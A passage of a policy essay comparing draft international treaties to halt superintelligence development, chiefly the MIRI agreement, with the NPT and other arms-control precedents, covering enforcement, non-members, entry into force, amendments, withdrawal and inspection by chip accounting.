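If the United States suspected China of a violation, or China suspected the United States, the accuser could complain, wait for an explanation and impose its own sanctions. If it appealed to the UN Security Council, the accused could also veto action there. The only measure left in the agreement would then be a Protective Action against a nuclear-armed state, and the accuser could block any later finding that it had acted wrongly.

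Making the accused member abstain would not help much while the Council has two members, because that member's main rival would become the only judge. The book version, which has fifteen members and makes ordinary decisions by majority, could at least reach a finding against either power. The finding would still be difficult to enforce, but an official finding by a mixed group of governments would be harder to dismiss than an accusation from a rival. Finke argues that, without technical controls, only minor material factors would bind great powers to an AI agreement, and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, an agreement needs a credible way to establish that someone has broken it.

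Technical controls might work better. Finke describes an arrangement where states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any state could halt the others' development by withholding its key. Article VII mentions remote deactivation of chips as a possible tool, but it gives that power to the Executive Council, where the accused state could again veto its use. Separate keys would solve the veto problem without military force, once chips are secure enough to support them. Governments would also have to accept that a rival could switch off their data centres during an unrelated dispute.

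For now, the relationship between the two leading powers would closely resemble the one that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends without any treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No great power makes a bid for AI dominance because each knows that its rivals would sabotage the attempt, first with espionage and covert cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default and that a moratorium without the threat of force would be ineffective. They also want clear rules of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services. The MIRI agreement would provide the inspections and add an agreed limit, which mutual sabotage lacks, so each side would know which projects the other considered intolerable.

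### Outside the agreement

Under Article I, only Parties may own or operate AI chips and chip-making capacity that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI implements this rule by restricting trade. Sales of AI chips or chip-making equipment to a state outside the agreement have a "presumption of denial", meaning the technical body refuses them unless there is a good reason to agree.

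The controls extend beyond AI chips. Parties also need the technical body's authorisation to sell outsiders any other advanced chip, defined as one made on a 28-nanometre process or better. Manufacturers were mass-producing such chips by about 2012, and they are in practically every recent phone and laptop, as well as many cars. The article has no presumption for or against these sales, but the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. Either could therefore interfere with an outsider's supply of ordinary electronics, for reasons that might have little to do with AI. A narrower definition would avoid this and still largely serve the agreement's purpose.

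A company outside the agreement could still rent chips inside it, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Scher and colleagues say Parties could go further and cut outsiders off from rented chips and even from finished AI models.

Outsiders face the same Protective Actions as members. Article XII refers to activities "in violation of" the agreement's articles, but a state cannot violate a treaty it never joined. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. An outsider has also not promised to refrain from reprisals. The NPT, by contrast, does not authorise attacks on outsiders such as India, Pakistan and Israel for having nuclear weapons.

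### Can a coalition do without some states?

A common objection to a halt is that countries outside it will overtake those inside. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they estimate that the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

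MIRI replies in a separate essay that the coalition does not need every country to join if it controls the chips. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and its existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete. It could not secretly train AI on the coalition's chips because monitors would be watching them. It would also struggle to recruit, because members would forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere and would fund safer jobs for them at home.

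According to the essay, most outsiders would probably join eventually. Members would get access to shared computing power, and poorer countries would get help with the costs of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials for their chip industries. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States or China, so this pressure could be very effective.

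Sanctions work less well on a government that is willing to accept poverty. The essay cites North Korea as an example of how the world treats a country that defies such norms, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions.

An outsider may not need new chips. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, thirty times the agreement's limit. The chips would have cost about $31 million in 2025, which almost any government could afford. They would also be a tiny fraction of the million or so leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can trace. An outsider would not have to follow the research ban either. If its algorithms improved threefold a year, the same 1,000 chips could do the work of 27,000 after three years.

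MIRI concedes that research outside the coalition might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a poorly equipped state many years. Such a state's progress would certainly be slower than the threefold rate, which reflects the work of thousands of researchers with enormous computing resources. But an outsider can now run downloaded models that do some of the research, so MIRI's estimate looks optimistic. Chip controls would still prevent an outsider from building a large AI industry. The coalition would have to rely on intelligence gathering and, in the end, force to deal with a small hidden stock of chips.

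The coalition might not have long to react. Finke considers an outsider that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Developers have completed a frontier data centre in as little as four months. The coalition could bomb a construction site in a small country within that time, but it would be very unlikely to bomb one in Russia. The argument for a partial coalition therefore depends on every nuclear power with a serious AI programme being a member.

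### Enforcement in the other texts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* deals mostly with people and companies that break the rules. It requires states to investigate credible threats and to report to the UN Security Council any individual or group they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI. Each state must also maintain and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit, or for cutting off access to a dangerous model. Such drills would be a useful addition to the MIRI agreement, which has no equivalent.

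The compute-cap treaty has fewer provisions for violations by governments. States must report suspected non-compliance, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each state has a general duty to enforce the treaty but chooses its own methods. The treaty does not address sanctions, military force or the treatment of states outside it.

The first phase of ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* relies on independent national regulators, oversight inside companies and a treaty that commits countries to the same rules. A regulator can withdraw a company's licence, but it has much less power over its own government. One critic, who examined the first phase from China's point of view, thought it mostly passed over the messier problems of political enforcement and incentives.

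The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives safety institutes the authority to pause a developer's work. For putting pressure on governments, Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify whether each state meets agreed standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as the European Union keeps non-compliant AI systems out of its market. Some evidence supports this approach, since treaties have tended to work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. The restrictions would give smaller countries a strong incentive to comply. But if the United States or China lost its certificate, the other certified states would have to restrict trade with one of their largest partners, and many would look for a reason to avoid doing so.

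*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) defends treaties that leave out force. It argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that, once leaders understand this, fear of a race may be enough to enforce a treaty. No rational state would want to build a superintelligence if it had even limited trust that others were not building one, and inspections could provide that trust. On this view, governments that believed in the danger enough to sign would seldom need the threat of air strikes to make them comply.

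The argument is persuasive for states that share the belief. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that some states may not share it and may be reckless enough to go ahead. Scher and colleagues wrote Article XII mainly for leaders who wrongly expect a hastily built superintelligence to benefit them. The compute-cap treaty provides only for reports and talks against such a leader, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto action by the Council.

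## Joining, amending and leaving

The MIRI agreement covers amendments in Article XIV and withdrawal in Article XV, but has no article on how a state joins.

### Entry into force

None of the fifteen articles covers signature, ratification or entry into force, although several deadlines run from the day the agreement enters into force. Parties have 120 days from that day to move their chips into declared facilities, and the first review conference takes place three years after it. People may keep using models that existed before the agreement entered into force, but new models must comply with the training limits. MIRI frames the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other nations would join later, so presumably it would enter into force once those two had ratified it.

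A later draft should state when the treaty enters into force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without such a rule enters into force when every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound. That works well with two negotiating states, but with twenty, the halt would not begin until the last parliament had approved the treaty.

Other treaties set very different conditions for entering into force. The compute-cap treaty would do so 60 days after any two states had ratified it, so Malta and Fiji could bring it into force without affecting any large AI company. The NPT needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the 2017 nuclear ban treaty entered into force 90 days after its fiftieth ratification, more than three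 years after it opened for signature. No state with nuclear weapons has signed it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it. For a halt, the best rule would probably name only the United States and China, since any other named state could also delay the treaty.

There would still be a gap between signature and entry into force, which for the NPT lasted twenty months. If frontier training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest models would use ten to fifteen times as much compute by the end of a gap that long. Developers would have a strong reason to hurry, because the agreement lets them keep using models that predate it. Signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify it, but that duty is vague. They could instead apply the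 training limits provisionally from the day of signature. Governments did this with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which regulated much of world trade for nearly fifty years without formally entering into force.

The text also leaves open who may join. If membership is open to everyone, a government could join mainly to buy chips. If the Executive Council must approve each application, the United States or China can keep a country out, and Article I then denies that country large-scale AI hardware. The agreement does not prohibit reservations, which let a state join a treaty but exempt itself from particular provisions. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits reservations to its articles. Without a similar rule, a government might try to gain access to chips without accepting challenge inspections.

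### Taiwan

China is very unlikely to accept Taiwan as a Party, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan instead declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept routine or challenge inspections, much as it accepts IAEA inspections of its nuclear facilities.

The precedent is weaker than it looks. Taiwan's government signed and ratified the NPT as the Republic of China, before losing its seat at the United Nations in 1971, although Scher and colleagues write that Taiwan follows the treaty without having signed it. The inspections therefore continued a commitment that Taiwan had already made. In addition, IAEA inspectors work for a UN agency, whereas the MIRI agreement directly involves American and Chinese officials in many of its checks.

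A declaration would not make Taiwan a Party, either. Read literally, Article I would forbid Taiwan to own the factories that supply everyone else, and the technical body would normally have to refuse it new chip-making machines. The agreement needs an exception that treats Taiwan as a Party for these purposes. The World Trade Organization may be a better model. Taiwan has belonged to it since 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a category that does not require statehood. A similar category in the MIRI agreement could give Taiwan rights as well as duties. Inspectors from third countries could carry out the inspections in Taiwan, although their findings would still go to Beijing under Article X.

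### Amendments by two governments

Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect when the members of the Executive Council agree on it. The Council must first send the proposal to every Party and explain its reasons and expected effects. Parties may recommend their own amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. The Parties do not vote on amendments or ratify them, and the article sets no minimum period between circulating a proposal and putting it into force.

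The United States and China could therefore bind India or France to terms that those countries had never accepted. For example, the two powers could end the exceptions for medical AI or lengthen the notice period for withdrawal, since their power to amend extends to Article XV. This is lawful if the other Parties accepted the procedure when they joined, but it is unusual. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and the NPT works the same way. The IAEA's statute does bind members to amendments they opposed, once two thirds of the membership has accepted them, but a member unwilling to accept an amendment may leave the agency. A Party would have to give up its large chip clusters to leave the MIRI agreement.

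The book version has the opposite fault. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, any Party may propose an amendment, a third of the Parties must support considering it, and all of them must accept it. If the Council recommends the proposal, silence counts as acceptance, but one rejection within 90 days is enough to defeat it. Suppose the treaty had 191 members, like the NPT, and each had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others:

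chance that an amendment passes = 0.99¹⁹¹ ≈ 15 per cent

The drafters present the unanimity requirement for amendments as following the NPT's rigid procedure, but the NPT requires only a majority that includes certain states. A compromise would be to require the consent of the United States, China and two thirds of the other Parties.

The Council must also hold a review conference every three years and invite all Parties. Article XIV gives the conference no power to change anything, so the other Parties could use it mainly to put public pressure on the Council. The NPT's members have never amended their treaty. They rely on conferences every five years to adapt it by consensus, but those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and they say it may need to be shorter still. At the rate they cite, algorithms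 would improve threefold each year and 27-fold between conferences.

### The right to leave

The MIRI agreement has unlimited duration, but a Party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". This wording matches Article X of the NPT. The compute-cap treaty also uses it, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* names the NPT as one of its models. The condition barely restricts withdrawal, because the state that wants to leave decides whether it has been met. The withdrawal clauses differ more in the notice they require and in what a departing state must do.

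| Text | Notice | Who receives it | Must the state give reasons? | Duties on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | All Parties and the UN Security Council | Yes | None |
| Compute-cap treaty | 6 months | UN Secretary-General | Yes | None |
| MIRI agreement | 12 months | Technical body | No | Give up or disable covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
| Book version | 12 months | World agency | No | The same |
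| Finke's recommendation | 4 months | Not specified | Not specified | None specified |

MIRI's draft should again require a government to give its reasons for leaving. If the government has to name the events that led to its decision, the other parties may be able to address them.

Finke recommends a much shorter notice period than MIRI's twelve months, because an outsider could build a frontier data centre in as little as four months and a member that had to wait a year to leave might fall behind. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites have notice periods longer than four months. MIRI's twelve months are meant to give the remaining Parties time to make sure the departing state has no dangerous hardware left.

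If nobody outside the treaty could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. No member could leave that treaty before the end of 1936. It ended for every member then, because Japan had given the required two years' notice in December 1934.

A minimum term like this might suit ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, which aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. The plan's published summary has no withdrawal terms. If the resulting treaty had none either, the Vienna Convention would allow withdrawal only if the parties had intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implied such a right. A state with that right would have to give at least twelve months' notice.

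Scholefield and colleagues' abstract outlining the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does not mention withdrawal either. A conditional treaty especially needs strict withdrawal terms, because members give up little until the safety institutes find a dangerous model, so they would be most tempted to leave just when the treaty was about to matter. Under the nuclear ban treaty, a state that is at war when its twelve months' notice runs out remains bound until it is no longer at war. The conditional treaty could similarly keep a state bound for as long as a pause was in force.

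### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites, North Korea gave three months' notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice in June after talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The next year the two governments agreed to freeze North Korea's plutonium programme, and the freeze lasted until 2002. The notice period gave the diplomats a deadline and kept North Korea legally bound while they talked, though it did not produce the freeze by itself.

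The second time, the notice period achieved almost nothing. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many governments do not recognise the withdrawal. The IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

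Article XV has the same loophole because it has no rule on suspended notices. A state that suspends its notice of withdrawal should have to wait the full twelve months if it decides to leave again. North Korea's neighbours also had more time to respond than states would have under an AI agreement. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon almost four years after inspectors left, whereas a state with a large data centre could exceed MIRI's training limit on the day it expelled its inspectors.

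Scher and colleagues cite the 2006 sanctions on North Korea, in Security Council resolution 1718, as a precedent for keeping a former Party exposed to Protective Actions. The resolution shows that leaving a treaty does not protect a state from international pressure. But it did not authorise military force, and its authority came from the UN Charter, not the NPT.

### A leading state gives notice

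Suppose that the United States gives notice of withdrawal on 1 January. If China gave notice instead, the problems would be much the same.

In January, the United States is still a Party and has its seat and veto on the Executive Council. It must either move its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment out of the country and into the control of someone the Council approves, or disable them permanently. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United States can reject every proposed recipient of its chips.

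From February to June, the technical body tries to organise the removal. If the United States held half of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts, it would have to ship or destroy about 28,000 a day to finish within the year. Article XV sets no intermediate deadlines, so nearly all the chips could still be running in the summer. The factories would be harder to give up, because the agreement defines advanced chips so broadly that plants making ordinary processors might have to close too.

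From July to November, China has to judge whether the handover is genuine. Inspectors can count the chips they are shown, but they cannot confirm that every copy of a model's weights is gone. Clusters of up to 16 H100s do not have to be surrendered, so American owners could lawfully keep 100,000 H100s at 6,250 separate sites and bring them together after the withdrawal. If the handover falls behind schedule, China can complain, but the United States can veto any finding against itself. By then, China would probably be preparing to resume its own AI development.

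If the United States has cooperated fully, it leaves the agreement at the end of December with almost no AI industry and little chip manufacturing. A government would seem to have little reason to give notice for that outcome. If the United States has refused to cooperate, it still has its chips and could exceed the agreement's training limit within hours. China must then accept this, race, or take a Protective Action against a nuclear power. For the two leading states, the year of notice is therefore mostly a warning and a last chance to negotiate.

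The withdrawal would also leave China as the only member of the Executive Council. China could then appoint the Director-General, approve inspections and amend the agreement alone, and it would have to pay the whole regular budget. Until China amended Article IV, no developer in any member country could lawfully train a model between the two thresholds without written approval from an American inspector. Many of the remaining Parties would probably leave too. To reduce these problems, a later draft should suspend a departing member's veto over its own departure and name the states that would take its seat.

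A government could also stop complying without formally withdrawing. Russia did something similar in 2023, when it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Article XV has no rule on suspension, so the remaining Parties would have to treat it as a violation.

### Duties after leaving

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The state remains responsible for what it did before it left. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

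A state that kept its chips in defiance of Article XV would therefore still be responsible for that breach after leaving. A new training run in the thirteenth month would not breach the training limits, because they would no longer bind the former Party. Article XV keeps the state exposed to Protective Actions but does not specify any continuing duties.

The drafters could add duties that continue after a Party withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a state leaves, and investors went on bringing claims against Italy after it left in 2016. A similar clause could keep the training limits binding on a former Party for twenty years. It would be harder to enforce, because a tribunal can award investors compensation but could not stop a training run. It would still give other governments a clearer legal basis for sanctions.

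Scher and colleagues say that the duty to surrender hardware goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties. A fairly close precedent is UN Security Council resolution 1887 of 2009, which encouraged exporters of nuclear technology to reserve the right to take back material and equipment from a buyer that left the NPT. Parties could attach the same condition to sales of AI chips. It would be useful against a country that imports its chips, but much less so against the United States or China.

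### Making it harder to leave

Scher and colleagues deliberately propose only what they regard as minimal deterrence, but they mention stronger measures that negotiators could add. For example, the United States and China could install switches in each other's covered clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. A country that left suddenly would then gain very little. But the other government could misuse the switches, and so could a hacker who gained control of them.

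Expiring licences would be less drastic. Manufacturers would build locks into all new AI chips, and the chips would stop working unless several Parties kept renewing their approval. With monthly licences, the departing state's new chips would stop within about a month, and a mistaken refusal would do no permanent damage. But older chips would have no locks, so this method would take several years to become effective even after engineers had made the locks secure.

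Parties could also place important data centres in third countries, where the hardware could be seized or destroyed if its owner left the agreement. This needs no new technology, but the host would have to be willing to defy a superpower. Armies and intelligence agencies would probably refuse to keep their computing abroad.

Finke's analysis shows a drawback of all these devices. Governments want a plausible way to leave in case their view of AI changes, and they may be more likely to cheat without one.

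Replying to a reader online, one of the MIRI agreement's authors said they had no particular expertise in this area and not much confidence in the withdrawal terms. The author did not expect leaving to be very attractive, because outsiders would lose access to AI chips or risk having the coalition disrupt their AI work. This argument applies well to countries that import their chips, but less well to the United States and China, which are better able to supply themselves and whose departure would do the most damage.

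## How closely the texts follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The compute-cap treaty and the MIRI agreement both have numbered articles, so they can be compared with the NPT clause by clause. The first column below summarises the official text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. Numbers in brackets refer to each draft's articles.

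| NPT article | Compute-cap treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| I: nuclear-weapon states may not pass weapons on | No member may transfer a model above the ceiling (II) | No Party may share banned research (VIII) |
| II: other members may not acquire weapons | Same ban for every member (II) | Same ban for every Party (I) |
| III: the IAEA inspects non-nuclear-weapon states | Members report large stocks of chips and promise to negotiate inspections (V, VI) | Every Party accepts inspection (IV–VII, X) |
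| IV: right to peaceful nuclear energy; exchange of technology | Good-faith work on sharing benefits (VII) | Only Parties may have large numbers of AI chips, under monitoring (I, V–VII) |
| V: access to peaceful nuclear explosions | None | None |
| VI: good-faith talks on the arms race and disarmament | Good-faith talks on ending an AI arms race (IX) | None |
| VII: regional treaties remain possible | Stricter national or group rules remain possible (XI) | None |
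| VIII: amendments; reviews every five years | Conference at least once a year; no amendment procedure (III, X) | Executive Council amends; reviews every three years (XIV) |
| IX: entry into force; definition of a nuclear-weapon state | Two ratifications; no classes of state (XIII) | No rule on entry; the United States and China form the first Council (III) |
| X: withdrawal | Same ground for leaving (XIII) | Same ground for leaving (XV) |
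| XI: five equally authentic languages | None | None |

The missing language clause is a small gap, but an agreement between the United States and China that depends on phrases like "materially advance" needs a rule for when the English and Chinese texts differ.

### Five promises of good faith

The compute-cap treaty follows the NPT's wording most closely. Its preamble adapts the NPT's opening lines about the devastation of nuclear war, and its Article IX repeats most of the NPT's Article VI with "artificial intelligence" in place of "nuclear". Miotti and Wasil left out "at an early date" and the commitment to disarm. The disarmament commitment was hardly needed, because Article II of their treaty already forbids every member to possess a model above the ceiling.

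The NPT uses the phrase "good faith" once, for disarmament, while the compute-cap treaty uses it five times, for sharing information, admitting outside investigators, creating an agency, distributing benefits and ending the arms race. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the NPT clause requires states to conclude disarmament talks as well as hold them, but thirty years later they have not done so. The Marshall Islands sued several nuclear-armed states over this in 2014, but the court found that it had no jurisdiction in the three cases it considered.

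Vagueness does little harm in a promise to share benefits, but it is a much more serious weakness in the clauses on verification, where the NPT is fairly strict. The NPT could rely on an agency that already existed, and it gave its first members 180 days to begin negotiating inspections and another eighteen months to bring an agreement into force. Many states missed those deadlines, some by decades, but the compute-cap treaty sets no date at all for creating its agency. The MIRI agreement allows only 120 days for moving the chips into inspected buildings.

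Scher and colleagues borrowed less of the wording. They took the NPT's ground for withdrawal and the form of its preamble, including the promise to cooperate on verification. Their clause on review conferences also uses the NPT's formula about realising the purposes of the preamble. The MIRI agreement improves on the NPT by obliging the Council to hold further conferences after the first review. The NPT requires these only if a majority of members ask for them.

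### One ban for everyone, two governments in charge

The NPT has two classes of state because five countries already had nuclear weapons and would not have signed a treaty that took them away. Nobody has a superintelligence, so the MIRI agreement can forbid it to everyone. It therefore has no class of states allowed to keep one, and no clause about disarming them. Its ban on everyone makes it closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids chemical weapons to all its members and required those with stockpiles to destroy them.

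The MIRI agreement keeps a weaker version of the NPT's cut-off date. Models above the ceiling stay lawful if they predate the agreement, and most of these came from American and Chinese companies. A Brazilian company could not lawfully train an equivalent, and no provision like Article VI obliges the owners of the existing models to give them up eventually. Anyone can download many of these models, which limits the inequality, but the best ones are private.

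The MIRI agreement is more equal than the NPT on inspections but less equal on governance. The five nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily, at sites they choose, whereas American and Chinese data centres would be under the same continuous monitoring as everyone else's. But under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons admit inspectors from an agency whose board they can hope to join. Under the MIRI agreement, other countries would admit officials from the United States and China, which lead the AI industry, without having a right to a seat on the governing body.

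Scher and colleagues write that their Executive Council emulates the "NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA. The NPT mentions it only in the article on amendments, which need the votes of every state on the Board. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains the same mistake. It also attributes to the NPT a rule from the IAEA's statute that reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology in each region.

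The IAEA's Board has 35 members and decides most questions by majority. The comparison suited the book version, whose council has fifteen members and also votes by majority, but the Board is a poor model for a council of two with vetoes. The remark was probably left over from the September draft. Another note in the November text still refers to an International Superintelligence Agency, which that version does not create.

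The IAEA is older than the NPT and legally separate from it, so a state can belong to one without the other. India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, yet both are members of the IAEA, have sat on its Board and have let it inspect some of their reactors. An AI agency with its own statute could likewise inspect chips in a country that refused to join the ban. The MIRI draft combines the agency and the ban in one treaty, although Scher and colleagues expect that real negotiators would divide its contents among several treaties, as they did with nuclear weapons.

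### Chips in place of reactors

The MIRI agreement lets countries use monitored chips, much as the NPT lets them use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which Article IV calls an "inalienable right". Scher and colleagues compare this arrangement to IAEA safeguards, under which a country may have nuclear material as long as inspectors can confirm that its use is peaceful. They expect access to chips to give governments a reason to join.

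The MIRI agreement gives states a stronger incentive to join than the NPT does in one way, because it does not normally let non-members buy AI chips. Article III of the NPT lets members sell nuclear material to non-members if the material itself is under safeguards, so for many years a state could stay out of the treaty and still buy reactors.

However, the MIRI agreement offers its members less than the NPT does. The NPT requires inspectors to avoid hampering a country's economic development. Under the MIRI agreement, if inspectors cannot verify what a cluster is doing, the owner must switch it off, whatever the cost. Members also have no duty to help each other. The book version invited voluntary contributions towards building members' expertise and beneficial uses of AI, but the November text removed this invitation.

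The benefits also differ. A power station does not become more useful as its fuel gets closer to weapons grade, so the NPT could offer members better reactors without helping them build better bombs. Scher acknowledges that more powerful AI systems are also more dangerous. Members of the MIRI agreement would keep roughly the AI they already had and get new systems for particular tasks. That would still be valuable, but less attractive than what Article IV offers.

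### Parts from other treaties

The MIRI agreement takes much of its machinery from elsewhere, particularly from treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Provision in the MIRI agreement | Where it comes from | What is different for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspections (X) | Chemical Weapons Convention | Either Council member can block one |
| No interference with satellites and other remote observation (X) | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and later US-Soviet treaties | Satellites can count missile silos but cannot see what chips compute |
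| Register of chip locations (V) | START I, under which the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams | Chips are smaller, more numerous and mostly in private hands |
| Keeping AI chips apart from other computers (V) | START I, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites | The two kinds of hardware often share buildings, so negotiators may drop the rule |
| Monitoring of chip use and tests of new models (VII, XIII) | START I, under which the two sides shared missile-test data | A training run sends out no signals that a rival can record |

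The last of these precedents concerns telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Under START I, signed in 1991, each side gave the other nearly all its recordings, with the equipment and explanations needed to read them. This shows that rivals can agree to exchange sensitive technical data, but it is weaker evidence that they could detect a secret training run, because each side could already see the other's missile tests and intercept the signals.

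Under START I, both governments gave and received the same kind of information. The MIRI agreement keeps that balance between the United States and China, but all other Parties would hand over data without receiving as much in return. For them, it works more like a non-proliferation treaty than an arms-control treaty between equals.

### The two blueprints

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, like the MIRI agreement, begins with a ban that exempts no group of countries. Unlike that agreement, it later provides for GUARD, a joint laboratory that would be licensed to possess powerful AI but would belong to many countries.

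The closest precedent for GUARD is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946, before the NPT existed. It would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the authority was operating. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until then. Under GUARD, somebody would similarly have to decide when American companies must hand over their best models.

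Of the drafts, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the least in common with the NPT's prohibitions and the most with its safeguards. A developer may train a model above the compute threshold if public inspectors can examine it, much as a country without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium under IAEA inspection. A known weakness of this approach is that a developer could come very close to a dangerous model while passing every audit, just as Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, near weapons grade, while inspectors were still visiting its plants.

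In other ways the conditional treaty is more even-handed than the NPT. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply it to military and government projects as well as private ones. They consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising ways to attract members, but their recommended provisions include neither. Members would need less compensation than under a ban, since they could keep developing AI until the institutes ordered a pause.

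### How much the nuclear analogy can support

Nuclear inspectors work partly as accountants. They check a plant's stock of uranium or plutonium with a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

This kind of accounting also works for chips, and is more exact, because chips have serial numbers and can be counted, while measurements of powders and liquids always have some error. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 H100s, receives 2,000 and sends 500 for supervised destruction. It should then have 11,500. If inspectors find 11,480, twenty are missing, which is enough for an illegal cluster.

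Accounting for the chips does not show what they were used for during the year. MIRI accepts that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so its agreement concentrates on hardware. But unlike plutonium, chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium. If that amount fell by two-thirds every year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability may have done, it would be 33 grams after five years.

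Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within a month, whereas a large data centre could pass MIRI's training limit in hours. The agency monitors a little over 700 nuclear facilities, and far more data centres might need checking.

Scher also notes that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop AI. This difference seems less of an obstacle than the accounting. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after ratifying the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The size of the industry may matter more than its ownership. Scher puts the market for ozone-damaging chemicals at about $10 billion and Nvidia's stock market value in August 2025 at $4 trillion. These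 figures aren't directly comparable, but Scher roughly guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times larger, which implies that it has far more money to lobby against a treaty.

The hardest difference to get around is that a single failure may be enough. Four states have built nuclear weapons since the NPT entered into force: India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. Israel had probably built its first ones before then. That is one new nuclear state every fourteen years. If violations of an AI ban occurred at random at the same average rate, then:

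chance of no violation = e^(−years ÷ 14)

Over the twenty years that *A Narrow Path* aims for, the chance of no violations would be 24 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, violations would have to occur only once every 390 years on average.

The calculation is crude and probably underestimates how well treaties work. Of those four states, only North Korea had joined the NPT before building its weapons. One violation by a member in 56 years would correspond to a 70 per cent chance of two decades without a violation, which helps explain why MIRI wants nearly every country to join the agreement. Scher also points out that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers too. That should make cheating less tempting, at least for governments that believe this. But governments had seen what a nuclear weapon does before they negotiated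 the NPT, and many still doubt that superintelligence is dangerous.

As with the use of force, Scher and colleagues cite the NPT and other precedents only to show that such measures are possible. They use separate arguments, specific to AI, for why the measures would work. The precedents are a fair answer to anyone who says that governments could never inspect data centres or restrict a technology. They are less convincing as support for the whole agreement, because states accepted each measure as part of a different bargain. The superpowers exchanged missile data when each had thousands of warheads, and the NPT's members accepted inspections partly in return for reactors. No government has yet accepted all of these measures at once for an industry as valuable as AI.

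Earlier negotiators also tended to leave out of treaties what they could not verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. MIRI's draft bans AI research even though Scher calls verification of that ban one of the plan's weak points. There are good reasons to ban the research, but the 1963 treaty is not a precedent for doing so.

The precedents also took years to negotiate. START I took nine years of intermittent talks, and the NPT took about three years from the first American and Soviet drafts to signature. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000 in nine years and by a factor of 27 in three.

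## Whether governments would accept these terms

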